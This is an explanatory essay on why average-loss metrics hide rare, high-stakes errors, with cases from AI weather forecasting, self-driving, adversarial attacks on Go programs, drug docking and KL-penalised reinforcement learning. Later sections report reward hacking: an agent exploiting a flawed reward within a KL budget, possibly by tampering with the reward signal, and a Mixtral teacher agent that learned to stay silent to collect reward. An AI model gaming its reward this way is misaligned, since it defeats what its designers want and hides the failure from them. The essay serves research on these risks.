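Most of the evidence so far comes from questions that researchers wrote about facts in text. In weather forecasting, driving and games, researchers can instead test a model against what happens next. They usually measure average performance in these fields by squared error, crash rate or win rate rather than log loss, but rare cases count for just as little in these averages.

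### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn from past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over a few hours, and they produce longer forecasts by repeating that prediction from each new result. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether FourCastNet, one such model, could forecast tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) stronger than any in its training data. That data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

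The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, because stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. For a third version, used as a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

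All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones. The version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the Category 5 cyclones about as well as the full version, but it failed to predict their strength. Its forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the study's threshold for Category 5 was 970. If a forecast began when the storm was already strong, this version predicted that it would weaken. The other two versions predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they also somewhat underestimated the storms' strength.

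For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, which suggests a moderate Category 3 storm. Nothing in the output would have shown a user that these forecasts were wrong.

This error is systematic, since it had the same direction in all five training runs. The cause was the lack of such storms in the training data. The same network design could forecast them after training on examples, so this isn't misspecification in the strict sense. The standard accuracy scores did not show the problem.

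### Transfer from similar events

The model did much better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and one without those from the North Atlantic. Each predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in the ocean where its training data had no strong cyclones, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the full version.

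Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although they can have equally low pressure and the training data contained plenty of them. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. The model apparently needed examples with similar physics, not just similar pressure.

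An event can therefore be unprecedented in one place and still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) mention a possible example in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because the rainfall resembled past extremes in other regions.

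A different kind of model has extrapolated further beyond its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, which generates rainfall scenarios for southeast Texas that engineers can use to test flood defences. They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then had the model generate 32 continuations from the initial rainfall of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34 percent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen produced storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of Harvey.

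However, StormGen had an advantage over FourCastNet because the researchers set it to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. The result shows that a model can generate realistic storms beyond its training range, but not that it can predict when they will occur.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value for the same grid point and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although a single heatwave can set records at many neighbouring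 points.

Across all weather over land in 2020, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time, and GraphCast and Fuxi also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models' forecasts of these records were too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each place had a soft cap on how extreme its weather could get. The pattern was the same in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

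Even a perfect forecast would show part of this pattern if it were designed to minimize squared error, because the forecast that does so is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. The best forecast by squared error is 39°C, which is three degrees too low if the record is broken. It also never predicts a record, despite the 50% chance of one. Underestimating records is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

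This argument does not fully explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation, not an average. In the example, a forecast that picked 36 or 42 at random would be exactly right on half the record days and six degrees too low on the other half. Its root mean square error on those days would be 4.2 degrees, which is worse than the average forecast's 3. To beat an ideal average on record days, a single simulation has to be biased towards extremes or use better information. Averaging also doesn't explain FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones, since all its versions learned to predict averages and only the one trained without examples of such cyclones failed so badly.

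In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used records set in 2022 to study both false alarms and misses. Zhongwei Zhang, a co-author, also led the earlier study. The table pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind record forecasts that were false alarms |
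|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES forecast heat records 1.5 times as often as they occurred, so it was biased towards extremes. But it forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred, so the AI models may have a real weakness in predicting those. The choice of reference data may also have given HRES a slight advantage, because those data come from the same forecasting system.

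The ranking depended on the score. HRES was generally best when Biegert and colleagues measured errors only on records that occurred, which ignores false alarms. On a score that also penalizes false alarms, HRES was considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. That score puts HRES at a disadvantage because it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When they statistically corrected every model's forecasts before scoring them, neither kind of model was consistently better. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had used the same kind of correction and found AI forecasts, especially those of GraphCast and Fuxi, more informative about extremes in most settings.

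The AI models in the table therefore systematically forecast records too rarely, but much of this error can be corrected. Their forecasts contain roughly as much information about coming records as HRES forecasts do, but a user who uses the AI forecasts uncorrected will miss most of those records.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022.

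The AI models were better than the physics-based ensemble both on average and on records. Three days ahead, they scored 24 and 21 percent better at predicting whether a heat record would be broken. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. The total probability that WeatherNext 2 gave to records was also close to how often they occurred. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's missed records to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse than the AI models at predicting when records would be broken.

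These results depend on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 796,000 in the European centre's operational analysis, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI models clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when judged by the operational analysis, which their developers had used to fine-tune them. Neither was consistently better when judged by ERA5. The AI models also did better when judged by readings from 5,778 weather stations, but 50 to 52 percent of the station records were hotter than all of their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses probably reflect local conditions that a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot capture.

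A better score on extremes can also come mostly from days when nothing extreme happens. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, with thresholds at the old record and at increasing distances beyond it. It measured these distances in units of the usual year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extreme. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' heat scores were 18 to 34 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record and 55 to 62 percent better two units beyond it.

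About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's gain at the old record came from cases in which no record was broken. When heat records were broken, its forecasts were 3 percent worse than the physics-based ones. They were 18 percent worse for records more than two units beyond the old one, though that figure comes from only 28 cases. Scoring only the records that occurred also favours an ensemble that predicts too many records, and the physics-based ensemble predicted heat that extreme about eight times as often as it happened.

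For cold more than two units beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's average error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. For wind, one of the four AI models was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. WeatherNext 2 was better at the old wind record at every lead time, but it lost this advantage for more extreme winds at long lead times. Ten days ahead, the probability it gave to winds more than two units beyond the old record was over five times too high, so its forecasts are clearly not capped at that record. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore reject a general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records.

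Tropical cyclones show that a model can be good at predicting one part of a rare event and poor at predicting another. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. For about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, FGN assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did. Its advantage in forecasting wind and pressure was also larger near cyclones than over the whole globe.

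But FGN made the strongest winds too weak at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's peak winds were within 10 percent of the reference on average. The error probably comes at least partly from the training data. ERA5 understates the winds in cyclones, and FGN's storms were about as strong as ERA5's even after fine-tuning on data with stronger storms. Fitting ERA5 more closely would therefore not remove this error. FGN reproduced the tendency of winds to rise as pressure falls, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Chalumeau and colleagues studied only storms that occurred, so their results do not show how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

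### Rare dangers on the road

Developers of self-driving cars also have few examples of dangerous situations to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that this shortage is the root cause of the difficulty in making the cars safe. Dangerous moments are a tiny share of all driving, and each involves so many variables, such as the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, that two are seldom alike. So even millions of test miles may contain few examples of any one kind of danger. The paper notes that medical diagnosis and aerospace systems have the same problem.

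Models learn about rare events slowly because most of the training data contains almost no information about them. If one moment in a million is dangerous and each training step uses 1,000 random moments, only about one step in 1,000 will include a dangerous moment.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, try to predict the probability that a dangerous event will follow within a given time. They observe that existing methods tend to be too cautious or to overlook dangers. Avoiding both is hard because dangerous events are rare. Suppose one moment in a million is dangerous. A detector that catches 99 percent of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of safe ones will still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. To make half its alarms real, its developers would have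 to cut the false alarm rate to about one in a million, and a detector that strict may miss more of the real dangers.

Their remedy is to train in stages, with dangerous events more common in the data at each stage. If a first stage could discard 99 percent of the safe moments and keep the dangerous ones, the events would become about a hundred times as common, and a second stage would bring them to about one in a hundred. A model trained on the final set learns from dangerous moments at nearly every step. But this depends on the early stages keeping the right moments. If the first stage misclassifies an unfamiliar danger as ordinary traffic and discards it, the later stages cannot train on it.

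A fleet's crash rate is also an average, and a low one is good evidence of safety on ordinary trips. Establishing safety in rare cases takes far more driving. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, then by the 3/*n* rule a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better.

That rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for cars that share the same software. Suppose the software handles junctions badly when the traffic lights are out, and a power cut turns off every light in a city. Hundreds of cars could get stuck within an hour, even though the flaw had added nothing to the crash rate for years. If the cars stopped, they might block an ambulance without causing a crash, and the fleet's crash rate would still look excellent.

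### Go programs in unusual positions

An opponent in a game can deliberately look for a model's weak spots. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program specifically to beat it. The second program's most successful method, the cyclic attack, leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it, apparently before KataGo detects the danger.

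The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move, presumably because the search still relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, also learned the attack and used it to beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo or to one lucky sequence of moves.

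KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. The researchers adapted an earlier attacking program to KataGo's December 2023 version, and the attacker won 65 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, the main developer added positions from that attack and another to the training data. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

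The new attack used a larger and more oblong ring, with different shapes of stones inside it. These differences have little effect on the best way to play, and humans can easily handle them. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against the particular rings it had seen without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger. The retraining made attacks succeed less often than they had against the original program and may also have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but as of May 2024 it had not removed the weakness.

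This error is systematic, but it has almost no effect on average performance because such rings seldom arise in ordinary games. Under Li and Teng's condition for a change of setting, the possible error depends on how much more common a situation is in use than in training. An opponent who knows the weakness can try to produce a ring in every game, so the rarity of rings in training does not protect KataGo. The win rates of 65 and 56 percent measure how KataGo does against someone looking for its mistakes, not how often it would make them against anyone else.

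### Easy questions chosen because a model failed

Kelly and colleagues also searched for failures to create Humanity's First Exam, a test of general-purpose models. They built its questions, which people find easy, from ones that some model had already got wrong. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions chosen at random.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and 86 percent when they had to be consistent. A question that a model always gets wrong lowers both scores equally. Since the single-try scores are at least 96 percent, such questions can account for at most about 4 of the 14 points lost under the stricter rule. The other 10 or more must come from questions that the models get right on some tries or in some versions. Asking several times and taking the most common answer could correct many of the occasional errors,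 but it would not help with a question that a model gets wrong nearly every time.

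## Why rare errors weigh so heavily in high-stakes decisions

Average loss ignores the stakes, so an error that barely changes it can still make someone choose a disastrous action.

Suppose an action produces 1 unit of benefit each time but has a small chance of causing 1,000,000 units of harm. It is worth taking only if that chance is below one in a million. Suppose also that the true chance is one in 100,000, but the model estimates it at one in 10 million.

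| | According to the model | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm per action | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected net result | +0.9 | −9 |

Someone who trusts the model will act and lose an average of 9 units each time, yet the model's error adds only about 0.000036 nats to the average loss on these predictions.

A larger error in the probabilities can do no harm. Suppose a second action with the same gain and harm has a true risk of one in 1,000, and the model gives one in 10,000. The excess loss is about 0.0014 nats, 39 times that for the first action, but both the true risk and the model's estimate are far above one in a million, so the user rightly refuses either way. If the two decisions come up equally often, a developer who corrects only one of the errors will lower the average loss much more by correcting the harmless one.

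We can work out how small the excess loss must be to rule out a costly mistake. If the possible harm is *S* units, a user who trusts the model acts only when its estimate is below 1/*S*. The action loses more than 1 unit on average only if the true probability is above 2/*S*. For large *S*, an error of that size has an excess loss of at least

$$\frac{2\ln 2 - 1}{S} \approx \frac{0.39}{S}$$

For a harm of a million units, the excess loss on this decision must therefore stay below about 0.0000004 nats. If the decision makes up only a millionth of the model's predictions, the *ε*/*p* bound requires the overall excess loss to be a million times smaller than that.

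A user can also allow for the error. If tests show that a model never underestimates this kind of risk by more than a factor of 100, the user can choose to act only when its estimate is below one in 100 million. That rule would prevent the bad decision in the first example, but it would also block the action when the risk really is one in 10 million, losing 0.9 units each time.

### The best fit and the best decision

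When a model cannot match the truth exactly, the version with the lowest average loss may not be the best one to act on. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the example of a nuclear plant whose operator is unsure of its temperature. The temperature is probably normal, but there is a small chance that it is near meltdown. Shutting the plant down has a moderate cost, while running it too hot would be a disaster.

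The operator describes this uncertainty with a single bell curve. The curve with the lowest average loss has the right mean and variance but underestimates the chance of overheating, so the operator keeps the plant running. Suppose the temperature is within a few degrees of 300 with 99 percent probability and within a few degrees of 400 with 1 percent probability, and the danger point is 380. The best-fitting curve has a mean of 301 and a standard deviation of about 11, so it puts the chance of exceeding 380 below one in a trillion.

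Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose choosing the approximation based on the decisions it leads to. Because the operator has only two options, many curves that describe the temperature badly still lead to the right decision. In small classification experiments, their method improved on the standard one, especially when some mistakes were worse than others. In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021), Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues developed ways to correct a neural network's predictions after training so that they favour decisions with better consequences. Both approaches need someone to specify in advance how bad each mistake would be, which the developer of a general assistant usually cannot do.

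### Searching for the best option

Rare errors matter more when someone uses a model to compare many options and takes the one with the highest predicted value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options that the model overrates as well as options that are good.

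*Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their value have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to some of their other figures confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart.

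Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods. In a simple case where true values and errors vary equally, this means moving each estimate halfway towards the average. This works for ordinary errors but not for a few enormous ones. If a model overrates one option in a million so much that its estimate is higher than that of any good option, and rates the rest accurately, this adjustment still leaves the overrated option ranked above the good ones.

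| Options searched | Chance of choosing an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The model's average error is the same in every row. Halving all the estimates would still leave the overrated options ranked highest, so the decision-maker has to know that such errors occur and distrust extreme scores in particular.

Chemists have run into this problem in drug discovery. To choose which molecules to make and test, they use docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that larger collections contained more good candidates, but also more molecules that scored well only because of flaws in the program. When they docked 1.3 billion molecules against one protein, over 98 percent of the 100 top-scoring molecules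 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Beyond the top 100,000, such errors almost disappeared.

They give an example in which 0.001 percent of molecules have falsely high scores. A collection of a million then contains 10 such molecules, and a collection of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the top 100 wastes 10 tests in the first case and all 100 in the second. The flaws are hard to fix in advance because they are too rare to show up in the usual trial runs and differ from one protein to another.

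Lyu and colleagues suggest spreading the tests over a wider range of ranks, since many molecules further down the list are about as likely to work. In their simulations of large collections, this reduced the share of false candidates from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. Another remedy is to rescore the leading molecules with different methods. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), this moved false candidates down the list for nine proteins while largely leaving the real ones in place. Rescoring works only if the second method has different flaws from the first.

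### How actions change the situations that arise

An agent's actions affect the situations it faces next, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) review how this affects an agent that learns by imitating a demonstrator. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in a fraction *ε* of the situations that the demonstrator encounters. Its first mistake may put it in a situation that the demonstrator would never have reached. Its training offers little guidance there, so it may keep making mistakes.

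An agent with an error rate of *ε* per step would make about *Tε* mistakes over *T* steps if no mistake affected later situations. If mistakes can compound, the limit is *T*²*ε*, according to a result by Ross and Bagnell that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite. For example, an agent with an error rate of one in 100,000 has about a 1 percent chance of making a mistake in 1,000 steps. If the first mistake makes every later action wrong, it leads to about 500 wrong actions on average, so the expected number of wrong actions is about 5 instead of 0.01.

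Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that brings the limit back to *Tε*, but it requires an environment where the agent can approximately recover from mistakes. Most of the theory also assumes that the environment restarts. For example, a driving program can learn from its crashes only if it gets a new car after each one.

### Limiting how far a model may stray

A language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its actions are tokens. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they start from a base policy *β*, usually a model that has learned to predict text, and train a new policy *π* to earn a high reward, often from a second model trained to predict human ratings. They often add a penalty on the KL divergence from *π* to *β*, written KL(*π*‖*β*), to discourage the new policy from doing things that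 the base policy would hardly ever do.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the base policy produces a reply that is overrated by at least *t* units with probability 1/*t*². A new policy gives a reply overrated by a million units once in 100,000 times and otherwise copies the base policy. Its average reward rises by 10 units, but its replies are no better. The base policy would give such a reply with a probability of one in a trillion, so the KL divergence is about

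$$10^{-5} \times \ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.00016 \text{ nats}$$

If the probability of an error of size *t* fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can achieve any average reward at any KL divergence above zero without being more useful than the base policy. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of a reply's true quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the results.

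Kwa and colleagues' tests on real reward models were fairly reassuring. The scores that two open models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences, and using the best one 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026 while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. But the tests measured whole scores rather than the errors in them, and the researchers think that errors in practice probably do depend on quality.

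### When the base policy is itself a prediction

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, identify a weakness in the base policy rather than the reward. Suppose a developer wants an agent with policy *π* to behave much like a group of trusted people with policy *τ*, but has only a model *β* that has learned to predict them. Training on average loss makes KL(*τ*‖*β*) small, and the penalty keeps KL(*π*‖*β*) small. Neither limits KL(*π*‖*τ*), which measures how far the agent strays from the people.

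Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5 percent. The model's excess loss is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, but its KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. If the agent were allowed a penalty of 5.3 nats, it could take the action every time.

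The direction of the KL divergence matters because it determines whose behaviour the loss is averaged over. A model's average loss is computed over the trusted people's actions, so giving a small probability to an action they never take barely raises the loss. But an agent that gains from that action can take it often.

One might hope that more data would make these probabilities too small to exploit. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that this does not happen for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts people's actions with Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before, such as the calendar reaching the year 2030. Once *E* occurs, some policy *π* earns nearly the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the imitator *ξ*, over all its remaining actions, is at most

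$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d \quad \text{bits}$$

*K*(*U*) is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward, and *K*(*E*) is the length of the shortest one that recognizes the event. *K*(*vξ*) is the length of the shortest program that computes a number used in the policy's search, which is the target reward *v* times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Choosing a slightly lower target can usually make this number simpler. The constant *d* is the length of the rest of the code.

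The proof uses the same idea as the program that carries on as before until step 10¹⁰⁰ and then changes:

1. Take any program that could explain the people's behaviour. Write a second program that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pursues the highest reward.
2. The second program is at most *Δ* bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−*Δ* times that of the first.
3. Since *E* has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions so far, and no amount of data has changed the ratio of their weights.
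4. When *E* happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^−*Δ* to people switching to the second kind of behaviour. An agent that switches uses at most *Δ* bits of its budget in total, however long it continues.

Suppose *Δ* is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. The imitator may give the switch a probability as low as 2^−1000, with no noticeable effect on its average loss. An agent with a budget of 693 nats can still make the switch with certainty. That budget is large for one action, but spread over a million actions it is less than 0.0007 nats per action.

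The limit does not depend on how long the imitator has trained. As simple events happen, those that remain take longer to describe, so *K*(*E*) increases. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even the logarithm of the logarithm of time, which is only about 3 after a billion steps, eventually grows faster.

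The theorem holds even if the people's true policy is among the imitator's candidates, so misspecification does not explain the result. Solomonoff's bound applies in that case, but it still allows the imitator to assign tiny probabilities to things these people would never do, and an agent can exploit those probabilities. So even then, the imitator may not be a safe base policy for an agent that pursues a flawed reward.

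The theorem shows that an agent can reach a high reward within a modest budget, but not that the result would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the reward differs from what the designers want and an agent might get the most reward by tampering with the reward signal. They do not conclude that developers should replace KL divergence with another measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, for example, an agent would raise the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfect model of the trusted people. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

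### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. In their simulated conversations, the base model played a student and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent received a higher reward when another program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The base model was also the agent's base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

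The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. A silent teacher and a silent student could collect this reward repeatedly. The agents spent most of their budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and maintaining it used very little of what remained. Those with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation.

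A larger divergence budget made the agent a worse teacher. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token there. A small average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that an agent still behaves like its base model.

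A budget of 10 nats is enough for a model to always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who was talking to them, so they think the base model overestimates the probability of silence. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Web text may well include transcripts with blank lines, in which case the base model's estimate could be about right.

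The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can easily push a language model into simple behaviour that earns more reward. It does not test whether the best way to earn reward is generally simple, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The researchers also excluded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others. They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes.

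### An imitator that asks when its explanations disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

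Suppose three explanations are plausible, and the possible actions are to send a payment or to wait.

| | Send | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Explanation B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Explanation C | 0 | 1 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0 | 0.7 |

The imitator never sends the payment on its own. It waits 70 percent of the time and asks for help the other 30 percent.

If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. If the trusted people would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and any finite limit on the divergence from the imitator prevents the agent from taking it.

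The true explanation stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for plausibility is low enough, and the probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible explanations, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Roughly 12,300 of those steps called for a restaurant recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4 percent of them. No client left in any of 20 runs, although the clients were programmed to leave if their recommendations clearly did not match their tastes.

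Unlike Cohen and colleagues' negative result, this guarantee depends on realizability. If every explanation in the set is wrong about black ice, they may all predict the same dangerous action, and the imitator will take it without asking. Nobody knows how to approximate the imitator well for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models could stand in for the plausible explanations, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important explanation. An agent that stays close to human behaviour may also be less capable than one that does not.

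Pessimism about the reward is easier to put into practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to score more cautiously, then used it to train a language model. The language model won 40.8 percent of comparisons when trained without a KL penalty and 36.0 percent when trained with one. The ordinary reward model worked much better with the penalty. This suggests that a cautious reward model can partly replace the penalty, although a win rate is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

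### When average loss is the right standard

In many decisions, the possible harm is small enough that underestimating it doesn't change the right choice. Suppose the harm in the first example were 1,000 units instead of a million. The model's estimate would still be 100 times too low, but the true expected harm would be only 0.01 units, so acting would be right. An insurer's loss on a policy is similarly limited if the contract caps the payout. Many rare errors, such as giving the wrong date for an obscure poem in a casual conversation, have no serious consequences.

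Even frequent mistakes may be acceptable if people can correct them. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then keep training the model on the cases that actually arise. When conditions change, the model may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the damage becomes serious. Christiano's formal goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, to be at most of the order of

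$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions before the model can learn from the results, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Suppose *k* is 100 and we ignore constant factors. If one decision can cost at most 1 unit, the limit on the average shortfall falls to 1 unit after 10,000 decisions and to 0.1 after a million. If one decision can cost a million units, reaching an average of 1 unit takes about 10¹⁶ decisions.

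This limit has been proved only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano argues that something similar should hold for neural networks too. The argument also assumes a good measure of how well each decision turned out. Without one, many small decisions could add up to great harm that nobody understands in time. A fast trading program may risk little on each order, but if it places thousands before anyone can stop it, *k* is large and the situation is no longer low-stakes.

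The drug searches are closer to Christiano's setting. A molecule that only looks promising wastes a test, but the test reveals the mistake before anyone takes the drug. Chemists can therefore tolerate a scoring method that has rare, large errors, as long as they do not use every test on the top-ranked molecules.

Average loss is the right standard when the predictions themselves are the product. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out that KL divergence is the right measure of an approximation's error when the task is to estimate probabilities. File compression is an example, because an extra bit takes up the same space whichever part of the file it comes from. For other uses, average loss is a good guide if mistakes do about equal harm, the cases in use resemble those in the test, and people can correct the model before its mistakes add up. A model that suggests the next word in an email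 can meet all these conditions, since the writer sees each suggestion and can ignore it. Average loss is a poor guide if someone uses the model to search for extreme scores.
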